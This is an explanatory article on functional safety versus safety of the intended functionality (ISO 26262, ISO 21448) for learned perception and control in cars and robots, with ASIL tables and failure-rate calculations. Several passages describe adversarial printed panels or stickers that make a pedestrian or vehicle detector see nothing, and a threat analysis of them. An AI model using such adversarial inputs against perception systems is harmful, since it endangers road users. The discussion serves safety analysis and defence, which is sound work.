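# Functional safety and AI safety in robots and autonomous vehicles: malfunctions compared with failures of systems that work as designed

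## What separates a malfunction from a working system that is unsafe

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with injuries caused by malfunctions in electrical, electronic and programmable systems, such as when a brake controller's processor fails or a robot arm's position sensor sticks. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the car industry adapted into ISO 26262, published in 2011 with a second edition in 2018. Robots also have their own standards, and ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 cover the control systems of machinery in general.

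Many of these machines now also contain a *learned controller*, a component for perception, planning or control whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned controller can lead to an injury while every part of the machine works as designed, and people can deliberately mislead it. AI safety in robots and vehicles is largely about these two possibilities. It is much less clear how far the methods engineers developed for broken parts help with either.

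An automated car might fail to brake for a person crossing the road with a bicycle. One possible cause is a failed cell in the memory that holds the camera image. The lens works, but the bad memory turns a band of the image into noise, and the detector (the program that marks people and vehicles in the image) misses the person.

Suppose instead that the hardware and code have no faults. The detector was trained on labelled photographs that showed people walking and people riding, but nobody pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags. When someone pushing such a bicycle appears, the detector misses them.

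Or suppose the photographs included plenty of such people, but someone has attached a printed panel to the bicycle, with a pattern computed to make the detector miss anyone standing behind it. The detector again detects nobody, and to a bystander these cases look the same.

The bad memory cell causes a *malfunction*, in which a fault keeps a component from doing what its design calls for. The shopping bags expose a *functional insufficiency*, a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned. The panel is an example of *deception*, the deliberate manipulation of what a working system senses or reads. An object, signal or text designed for this purpose is an *adversarial input*.

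A mechanic can fix the malfunction by replacing the memory, but replacing the computer that runs the detector, or adding a second one, will not help it detect the person with the shopping bags. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a study of an emergency braking system, describes the system's learned detector as deterministic and stateless, meaning its output depends only on the current image. Two identical copies will therefore miss the same person in the same image, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

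### From fault to injury

ISO 26262 defines terms for the memory case, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies them to cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make a part of the system fail, here the dead memory cell. It may cause an *error*, a difference between a value in the machine and the correct value, here the noisy band of pixels. The error may lead to a *failure*, in which the part no longer behaves as its designers intended. Neither step is certain, since a dead cell in unused memory produces no error and one wrong pixel may not cause a missed detection. Some faults are random, such as a memory cell wearing out, while systematic faults, such as programming mistakes, are present in every copy of the product.

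A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, where harm means injury to people. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in the context. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in the main standards. In ISO 26262, a hazard arises from "malfunctioning behavior", so functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions.

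The companion standard, ISO 21448, is titled *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which the industry shortens to SOTIF. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The standard reuses the older definition of a hazard but replaces the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" (ISO, 2022). The definition now clearly covers the case of the person with the shopping bags, which was uncertain under the older wording.

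ISO 21448 defines its own causal chain. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance in the scene that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. In the example, the detector has a performance insufficiency, and the loaded bicycle is the triggering condition. The result is an output insufficiency (the missing entry in the detector's list of objects), followed by hazardous behaviour (the car drives on). ISO's own example is a false detection, in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

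An inspector can find a fault such as a dead memory cell while the car is in the garage. To find a functional insufficiency, an engineer has to consider the scene, because the insufficiency exists only in relation to one. For example, a detector's inability to recognise tractors matters on country roads and perhaps nowhere else. ISO calls an insufficiency "potential" until somebody has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

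Two further terms describe the mismatch between a system and its surroundings, and they are easily confused. The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions (road, weather, speed, place, time) for which the makers designed the system. *Distributional shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A car designed for town driving may encounter a person pushing a loaded bicycle at noon, a situation well within its ODD that may still be unlike anything in its training data. Keeping a car within its ODD may therefore make distributional shift rarer, but does not prevent it.

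When something goes wrong, the classic response is to enter a *safe state*, a condition without unreasonable risk, such as standing still. For automated vehicles, ISO names the "minimal risk condition" as the counterpart. The system must detect the problem before it can enter either. A memory check can detect a dead cell, but no comparable self-diagnosis can detect the problem with the bicycle, because no part is in an abnormal condition. Standing still is also not always safe. Koopman and Widen point to robotaxis that blocked emergency crews by immobilising themselves to avoid a crash.

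### How the car standards divide the causes

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems and grades them by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with the label QM where no level applies. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need to supplement the standard emerged while experts were revising it between 2016 and 2018, because it concentrated on failures. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already called for a broader definition of hazard that would include harm from the interaction of people and vehicles when nothing has malfunctioned.

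ISO 21448 addresses systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed. It applies to functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms for an accurate picture of the surroundings. It excludes airbags and stability control, for which established tests exist. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising a motorway assistant. A draft ISO standard, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, extends the approach to diggers and similar machines.

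Cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Analysts who follow it look for attack paths, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) defines as sets of deliberate actions that realise a threat. They then rate the feasibility of each path, from very low to high, by the time, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. The table below summarises ISO's overview of which causes each standard covers.

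| Cause of a hazardous event | Standard |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| Attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities of the vehicle | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Surroundings, such as other road users, passive infrastructure, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several narrower standards |

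ISO 21448 does not cover faults that fall under ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats, hazards that come directly from a technology (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), most cases of fire and electric shock, or deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Its definition of misuse includes human behaviour that the maker did not intend but excludes use intended to cause harm.

The printed panel on the bicycle is hard to classify under this scheme. Light from a real object passes through a clean lens to a working detector, and nobody has entered the car's network, altered its software or forged a message. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the case only if a detector's sensitivity to certain patterns counts as a security vulnerability of the vehicle. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) treat it as one in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They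 run a threat analysis on a sticker that makes a neural network report an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rate the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to come physically close, and the resulting risk as high. The remedies they list are physical robustness and adversarial training (training the model on manipulated examples). These are improvements to the model, which an engineer would also try against a functional insufficiency, rather than conventional security controls such as a firewall.

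There is a good case that a detector's weakness to certain printed patterns belongs under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A shirt whose print happened to confuse the detector would be a triggering condition under that standard. If somebody wears the same shirt in order to confuse the detector, it becomes an attack, which the standard excludes. The only difference is the wearer's purpose, which no test of the detector can reveal. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) for a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a learned component. It discusses no security concerns because SOTIF excludes hostile attacks. This follows the standard correctly, but the safety case therefore gives pedestrians no assurance about prints worn to confuse the detector.

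### Cases on the boundary

Mislabelled training data is the hardest case to classify. Suppose annotators labelled people pushing bicycles as bicycles. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), which works from IEC 61508, classes biased datasets and fragile models as systematic errors, much like software bugs. That fits if the annotators broke a written labelling rule, because they departed from the design. But if the rule required them to label anything with two wheels as a bicycle, they followed it correctly, and the flaw is an insufficiency of specification. The trained network would be the same in both cases. Investigators could tell them apart only from the documentation, so it is worth keeping, but the distinction is probably of little use once the car is on the road.

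Possenti and colleagues classify sensor problems by origin. Hardware, calibration and software defects are faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262, while interference from the environment belongs to ISO 21448. By that rule, a camera knocked out of alignment has a fault, and mud or ice on its lens is a triggering condition. The rule is harder to apply when a camera sits slightly askew but within its permitted tolerance. Nothing is then abnormal, so if the detector misses people at that angle, the insufficiency lies in the detector or in the choice of tolerance. ISO itself includes sensor mounting and the optical properties of the windscreen among the factors that can matter for SOTIF. Possenti and colleagues note that work on perception commonly calls everything that corrupts a sensor's output a "fault", and they do the same. Their software for imitating such faults has 94 routines and covers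 both categories. The same method evidently works for both, so readers can't tell from the word "fault" in a study's title which standard its results serve.

A system can also be unsafe because a requirement is missing or wrong. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 rests on the implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. But a cruise control can follow too closely without violating any requirement if its specification is incomplete on headway, which is an example ISO uses for an insufficiency of specification. In other cases, the requirement exists but is wrong. Koopman and Widen cite a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, against traffic law. The maker had to recall the cars even though they worked as programmed. ISO 21448 does cover such cases, but Koopman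 and Widen doubt its premise that developers can write complete enough specifications before they release a vehicle onto public roads.

A system can end up outside its ODD for several reasons, and the reason determines how the event is classified. If a driver switches on a motorway system in a city, ISO calls it direct misuse, whether or not the car has a function to prevent it. If a broken positioning unit reports a motorway where there is none, the car has malfunctioned. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a third case, in which the perception software of a hands-off driving system misclassifies the road as meeting the conditions and lets the driver release the wheel. Its ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM and required no safe state, because the driver remains responsible. Its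 SOTIF analysis of the same event found that severe injury was possible and that the risk needed further assessment, and traced one possible cause to a hidden flaw in what the model had learned. A driverless car has no driver to fall back on. Koopman and Widen conclude that the definition of safety must include enforcing the ODD, with an acceptable response when an unforeseen event forces the vehicle out of it at short notice.

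### Whether "unintended behaviour" already covers model errors

On one reading, ISO 26262 covers the errors of learned models. The standard defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". A car is designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, so on this reading failing to detect one is unintended behaviour. Failing to recognise the unfamiliar bicycle is then as much a malfunction as the dead memory cell.

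People apply this reading more often than they argue for it. Pavlitska and colleagues treat a network's failure to detect objects in unseen conditions as a malfunction in an ISO 26262 hazard analysis and assign it a safety goal. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* enters missed detections in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the causes of a failure, as if each were a random failure with a constant probability. But the detector in that study is deterministic and only the images vary, so the probability holds only while the images on the road resemble those used to estimate it. Distributional shift invalidates that estimate, which cannot happen in the same way to the failure rate of a memory chip.

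*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the same definition but draws the opposite conclusion. It holds that functional safety covers hardware and software faults or errors only where they make the item deviate from its intended behaviour, and that the safety of the intended behaviour itself needs a different standard. Most of the literature agrees. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) reports that people typically take malfunctioning behaviour to mean random hardware faults or systematic errors, and Abbaspour and colleagues hold that the ISO 26262 analysis is not designed for the performance limits of AI components. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) takes a middle position, holding that both standards address component insufficiencies but that ISO 26262 does so inadequately where the components use AI.

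The distinction depends on what "intended" means. ISO 21448 defines intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal, allowing for the inherent limits of the components and the technology. If the developer knows that the detector misses one pedestrian image in a hundred, those misses are part of the intended behaviour. This is counterintuitive but consistent. However, ISO 21448 is the later standard, so its definition cannot settle what the word means in ISO 26262. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates the two on practical grounds, because they need different measures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe.

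The wide view is hard to refute as a reading of the sentence, but the narrow view is more useful because it directs engineers to measures that might find the problem. Checking a product against its design will not reveal the problem with the person carrying shopping bags if the design never mentioned such a person. The narrow view also carries a danger that Abbaspour and colleagues describe from industry. Teams see the label QM on a component, assume the component is harmless, and skip the SOTIF analysis. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in vehicles, tailors and extends both standards, so for learned components the choice between the two views matters somewhat less than it did.

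ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both being revised. The third edition of ISO 26262's software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, is at the stage where member bodies comment on a draft. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gave the end of 2027 as the likely date for the new edition. The second edition of ISO 21448 has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026, according to the catalogue of the Serbian standards body ISS. The catalogue's description of its scope still excludes deliberate abuse.

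## Calculating the risk from malfunctions

With good records, engineers can estimate how many memory cells will fail in a million cars over a year, even though they cannot predict when a particular cell will fail. Functional safety relies on such estimates. Engineers first judge how much harm a malfunction could do, which determines how rare it has to be. They then add up the failure rates of the parts and check whether the total is low enough.

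### Which faults have a failure rate

IEC 61508 separates *random hardware failures*, which come from the degradation of parts, from *systematic failures*, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove. *Systematic and random error in systems*, a mailing-list thread on system safety, quotes the standard's reason for treating them differently. Components degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, so equipment with many parts has random hardware failures at a predictable rate, though at unpredictable times, whereas systematic failures do not occur at a predictable rate.

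Suppose a steering program contains a sign error that takes effect only when the driver reverses on a steep slope. An analyst could count the resulting failures per hour of driving, but the figure would mostly reflect how often people reverse on steep slopes, and it would fall to zero once a programmer corrected the sign. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO* (2016) warns that analysts who work with probabilities may overlook such failures for this reason. ISO 26262 deals with them through rules on how people specify, write, review and test a system. The rules become stricter as the ASIL rises, but nobody calculates the probability that they have worked.

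In the same mailing-list thread, Morgan (2018) calls the definition of a random failure incomplete, because stray photons can flip a bit in a memory that has not degraded. The ISO 26262 definition, as quoted in *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014), covers such flips because it requires only that the failure can occur unpredictably during the life of the hardware and follows a probability distribution.

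### Rating a hazard

*Hazard analysis and risk assessment* is the procedure that determines an ASIL. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, applied it to a generic steer-by-wire system, in which no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the road wheels in normal driving.

NHTSA's analysts listed 24 functions of the system and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For example, one function is to sense how hard the driver turns the steering wheel. Applying "incorrect direction" to it gives a malfunction in which the sensor reports a pull to the left when the driver pulls to the right, so the car swerves the wrong way. The analysts identified 138 malfunctions, 84 of which could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle. Many of these had the same result on the road, and after merging them with the findings of another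 method, the analysts had six hazards, including unintended sideways motion and complete loss of steering control. NHTSA notes that the list of 138 is not exhaustive, because the number depends on how the analysts define the system and interpret the guidewords.

The analysts then imagined each hazard in 14 driving situations, which differ in speed, type of road and the presence of pedestrians, and gave it three ratings:

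- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death). One method in the standard assigns S3 when the chance of an injury in the top two grades of a medical scale exceeds 10%.
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It describes how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It describes whether the driver or other people nearby could prevent the harm by reacting in time.

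For unintended steering, one of the situations was a country road with oncoming traffic at 100 to 130 km/h. The likely crash is head-on, so severity is S3. Cars may well spend more than a tenth of their driving time in this situation, so exposure is E4. A driver can do little about a car that swerves by itself at that speed, so controllability is C3. The table in ISO 26262 then gives ASIL D.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
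|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Every entry in the table follows from the sum of the three digits. A total of ten, which only one combination reaches, gives ASIL D. Nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The table does not include the probability of the malfunction itself, because the ASIL is meant to set how improbable the malfunction must become.

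A hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation, and the analysts turn the hazard into a *safety goal*, a requirement on the vehicle as a whole. Here the goal is to prevent unintended self-steering in any direction under all operating conditions. The steering manufacturer JTEKT also assigns ASIL D to ordinary electric power steering. NHTSA rated some steering hazards lower, giving ASIL B to misleading feedback through the steering wheel and ASIL A to drag from badly positioned rear wheels. Abbaspour and colleagues rated brake-light failures ASIL B and the loss of the rear lights on both sides ASIL A.

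The ratings are judgements, and controllability is probably the least reliable of them once a car drives itself part of the time. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, covers cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. It treats attentive and inattentive drivers as separate cases because people find it hard to stay engaged when they only have to watch. In the table, a hazard with S3 and E4 is ASIL B if the driver can easily control it (C1) and ASIL D if the driver cannot (C3). Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to raise the ASILs of some systems for this reason.

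### Targets for the hardware

Engineers usually state failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The chipmaker Infineon lists the targets in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262:

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, per hour | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |
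| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

The hourly limit applies to each safety goal. Suppose a million cars drive 400 hours a year each, and their steering only just meets the ASIL D limit. Together they drive 400 million hours a year, so about four cars a year would have a random hardware failure that violates the goal. Some of those failures would happen in a car park or on an empty road. Over a typical operating life of 9,500 hours, about one car in 10,500 would have such a failure.

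The percentages concern the structure of the design. A *single-point fault* violates a safety goal by itself, with no safety mechanism to stop it. Where a mechanism exists but misses some faults, the part that gets through is a *residual fault*. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware that belongs to neither group:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate

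A *latent fault* does no harm by itself, but nobody notices it, for example when a backup power supply has been dead for months. The latent fault metric is calculated on what remains:

latent fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

These ratios are useful because data on component failures are poor. If a handbook overstates every failure rate by a factor of two, the hourly figure doubles, but the ratios stay the same.

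Robots and other machines use different scales. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which IEC 62061 applies to machinery, while ISO 13849 has performance levels (PL) from a to e. For functions that operate continuously or often, the levels correspond to these rates:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | no level | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
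| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | no level |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, means one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running. The ASIL D limit falls on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. People usually compare ASIL D with SIL 3, but ISO 26262 contains no official conversion. A low failure rate alone does not earn a level on any of these scales, because each also sets requirements for the design and the development process.

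### Adding up the failures

Engineers trace the links between parts and hazards in both directions. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure and its possible causes, and later adds how likely each cause is and how likely the design is to detect it. NHTSA's FMEA of a generic steer-by-wire system identified 16 failure modes and 110 potential faults. It left out the likelihoods because a generic system has no real components to supply the data. When an FMEA includes failure rates and detection rates, engineers can use it to calculate the hardware figures in the table of targets.

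A *fault tree* starts with the hazard and works down to the events that could cause it, joining them with OR and AND. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques* uses the example of a warning light that fails to appear if a resistor breaks, a capacitor short-circuits, or both of its lamps burn out. When the probabilities are small, the analyst adds those of events under an OR and multiplies those of events under an AND. The total for this circuit is 5.061 FIT. A second lamp greatly reduces the calculated risk because two events that each have a chance of one in ten thousand have a joint chance of one in a hundred million.

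The article then applies the method to electric power steering. A chip called an H-bridge driver controls the current to the steering motor, and an overcurrent failure in the chip could turn the wheels without a command. The estimated rate of this failure is 28 FIT, nearly three times the ASIL D allowance. Software therefore compares the measured current with a plausible value and opens a relay to cut the power if the current is too high. The estimated *diagnostic coverage* of this safety mechanism, the share of the chip's faults that it can detect and control, is 90%. The remaining 10%, or 2.8 FIT, counts as residual.

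The other 25.2 FIT can still cause harm if the safety mechanism has already failed. Suppose the relay fails at a rate of 10 FIT and nobody tests it. Over 9,500 hours, the average chance that it has already failed is about 1 in 21,000, so the two failures together contribute only about 0.0012 FIT. The steering system in the article tests its relay at every start, which reduces the figure further. Nearly all the calculated risk from this chip therefore comes from the faults that the check misses. The chip's 90% coverage is below the 99% that ASIL D requires across the hardware, so other parts with better coverage have to raise the overall figure.

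*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives the example of a ready-made control unit that uses 3 of the 10 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for all the other hardware to share.

An ordinary fault tree ignores the order in which parts fail, but that order can change the outcome. If a chip fails while the relay that shuts the system down still works, the system only shuts down, but if the relay fails first, the car may steer by itself. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses dynamic fault trees, which take this order into account, to compare ways of distributing an ASIL D guidance system over its hardware. The method can also handle combinations of three or more failures, while most analyses under ISO 26262 concentrate on single failures and pairs.

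### What each safety mechanism catches

*Error-correcting memory* stores a few check bits with each piece of data. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit and detects two, so it can handle dead cells and bits flipped by radiation. It would have corrected the error from a single bad cell in the camera memory before the pedestrian detector read the image. It can't detect a wrong number that a processor calculated and then stored correctly.

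*Lockstep* processors catch many of those wrong calculations. Two processor cores run the same instructions on the same data, and a comparator checks that their results agree. A fault in one core produces a mismatch, but with only two cores the comparator cannot identify the faulty one, so the system typically resets or shuts down. Lockstep does not detect programming errors, because both cores execute them in the same way.

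A *watchdog* is a timer that the main program must reset at regular intervals. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the timer runs out and triggers a restart or a safe state. A watchdog does not detect a program that resets the timer on schedule but calculates wrong results.

Designers combine these measures because each leaves gaps that another can fill. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that received full ASIL D certification in 2025 with lockstep cores, error-correcting memory and protection for its internal data connections. Engineers insert faults on purpose to measure how many such mechanisms catch, and researchers have since extended this method to computers running neural networks. Andreasyan and colleagues list these fault-injection campaigns among the main costs of certification.

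*Redundancy* means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that the system can keep working if one is lost completely. With three controllers, the system can compare their outputs and block the one that differs from the other two. NHTSA also describes an arrangement with two pairs of controllers, in which a pair drops out as soon as its members' outputs differ. Power supplies need to be redundant too, since three controllers on one battery cable all stop when the cable breaks. ISO published guidelines for steer-by-wire systems in 2026, and the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* stresses redundant control paths and power supplies. The ASIL affects how much redundancy designers use. In the ISO 26262 table that *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces, independent parallel redundancy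 in software is recommended for ASIL C and highly recommended for ASIL D.

### What the calculation assumes

The method needs a written specification of the required behaviour, because a failure rate measures how often a system departs from it. ISO states that the hardware part of ISO 26262 does not cover normal performance. The computer that runs a pedestrian detector could therefore easily meet the 10⁻⁸ target while the detector misses people with loaded bicycles.

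Analysts must also be able to list the ways each part can fail. This is feasible for a resistor, which can break, short-circuit or drift from its proper value, but much harder for a modern driving computer. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* says that automated vehicles need hardware orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car controllers, and that many of the detailed analyses are very burdensome or even impossible for such hardware. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of the ways a learned detector can fail.

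Of the assumptions in the calculation, independence lowers the calculated risk the most. In the steering example, the combined failure of chip and relay contributed about 0.0012 FIT. But if the excess current welded the relay's contacts shut in one chip failure out of a hundred, these failures would add about 0.25 FIT, roughly 200 times as much. According to *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques*, there is evidence that analysts tend to believe events they have drawn separately are independent, even where an objective observer would find a correlation. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* takes the useful precaution of grouping together all subsystems that share a resource and that a single fault could affect, which makes it harder to count them as separate safeguards.

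Failure rates also have to be reasonably stable for the calculations to work. Components tend to fail more often when they are new and again when they wear out, with a long flat period between (the "bathtub curve"), so the calculations use the flat period. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, considers the argument that early failures are systematic, because a factory with a zero-defects policy ought to find and remove their causes. Even for the flat period, failure data vary widely between sources. If a part's handbook rate is 5 FIT but it fails three times as often, the actual rate is 15 FIT and the design no longer meets ASIL D.

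Finally, the system must have a safe state that it can reach in time. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that under ISO 26262, the total time needed to detect a fault and enter the safe state must be shorter than the time between the fault and the hazardous event. Moving functions onto one central computer can shorten the delays, but that computer then becomes a single point of failure unless designers duplicate it.

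Power steering has a safe state with the motor switched off, because the driver can still turn the wheels by hand. A steer-by-wire car with a mechanical backup can engage a clutch to give the driver similar control. Without the backup, switching off the system at speed would leave the car with no steering. NHTSA's solution is a *fail-operational* design, which keeps steering after any first electronic fault and warns the driver that the car needs immediate service. This design depends on the driver noticing the warning and getting the car repaired, so a driverless vehicle would need some other way to take itself out of service.

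## Analysing hazards in a system that works as designed

Engineers can look up how often a relay fails, but no handbook lists how often a pedestrian detector will encounter someone pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags, or a circumstance that nobody has thought of. Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, analysts therefore search for such circumstances and then make a statistical argument about the ones they have not found. The search resembles the hazard analysis for malfunctions, but the statistical argument is much harder to make than its hardware counterpart because several assumptions that hold well enough for relays do not hold for a learned controller.

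### The procedure in ISO 21448

Analysts start from a description of the function and list the hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason or driving on towards a person. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, they then remove a behaviour from the list only if every hazard it could cause is harmless or generally controllable. For each remaining behaviour, the analysts set an *acceptance criterion*, a statement of how much risk counts as reasonable.

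They next look for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, use the example of an automated car behind a lorry that carries sheets of ice. The car has a performance insufficiency because its sensors can observe the lorry's load only partly. The ice is the triggering condition. The car fails to increase its distance, and a sheet that slides off may hit it. The same injury can also occur if the designers specified an evasive manoeuvre that is inadequate for falling loads. When the ice falls, the car swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane, a collision-avoidance system breaks off the swerve, and the ice hits the car. An analyst who finds only the sensor problem will underestimate how often falling ice injures people.

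If the risk is too high, the designers change the function, perhaps by adding a sensor or lowering the speed limit, and repeat the analysis. Putze and colleagues report that the designers can move on only when the remaining risk is below the acceptance criteria and no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A manufacturer therefore cannot offset a poor record with wheelchair users against a good record with everybody else. The engineers then plan the tests, test known hazardous scenarios, search for others, decide whether to release the system, and monitor it in use.

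The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The loaded bicycle is in area 3 until a tester or an accident reveals it. It then moves to area 2, and to area 1 once the car handles it safely. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A maker could fix hundreds of rare scenarios and leave most of the risk in a common one. Engineers can evaluate area 2 scenario by scenario, but they need statistics for area 3 because nobody can list the scenarios in it. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

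Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. They propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as any potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard.

### From a tolerable risk to a test target

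An acceptance criterion does not have to be a number. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, compares an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping assistant with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle. For numerical criteria, the published standard lists several principles. A maker can show that the system is at least as good overall as comparable existing systems, that it prevents more harm than it causes (a "positive risk balance"), that reducing the risk further would not be reasonably practicable, or that it adds little to people's natural death rate.

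The standard's worked example is emergency braking that activates for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues explain that unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 such collisions, the limit is one unintended braking per 2 million km. This limit is strict because most unintended braking does not end in a collision, but it is also lenient because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so the benefit that justifies the limit is smaller than the figure suggests.

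A *validation target* turns the criterion into something testers can check, such as a distance to drive without an event. Testers would have to drive extremely far to observe injuries directly, so the standard shows how to convert a limit on injuries into a limit on the behaviour that precedes them:

acceptable rate of the behaviour = acceptable rate of harm / (P(dangerous situation) × P(nobody can control it) × P(severe outcome))

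Suppose the criterion allows one injury from unintended braking per 100 million km. Suppose also that a vehicle is close behind in one in five cases of unintended braking, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in a tenth of those cases, and that a tenth of the collisions injure somebody. One case of unintended braking in 500 then causes an injury, so the criterion allows the system to brake unintentionally once per 200,000 km.

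Putze and colleagues raise three objections to this calculation. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain, but the standard's notation omits this dependence. Second, the calculation covers only one hazardous behaviour. Several may cause the same injury, as with the ice, and analysts then have to add up their contributions. Third, the probabilities in the denominator depend on the car as well as on traffic, so a maker can't copy them from an earlier product. For example, a car whose route planner prefers motorways will follow more lorries than one that avoids them. The third objection is the most serious in practice, because the whole reduction in testing comes from those probabilities.

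### A QM rating alongside a SOTIF hazard

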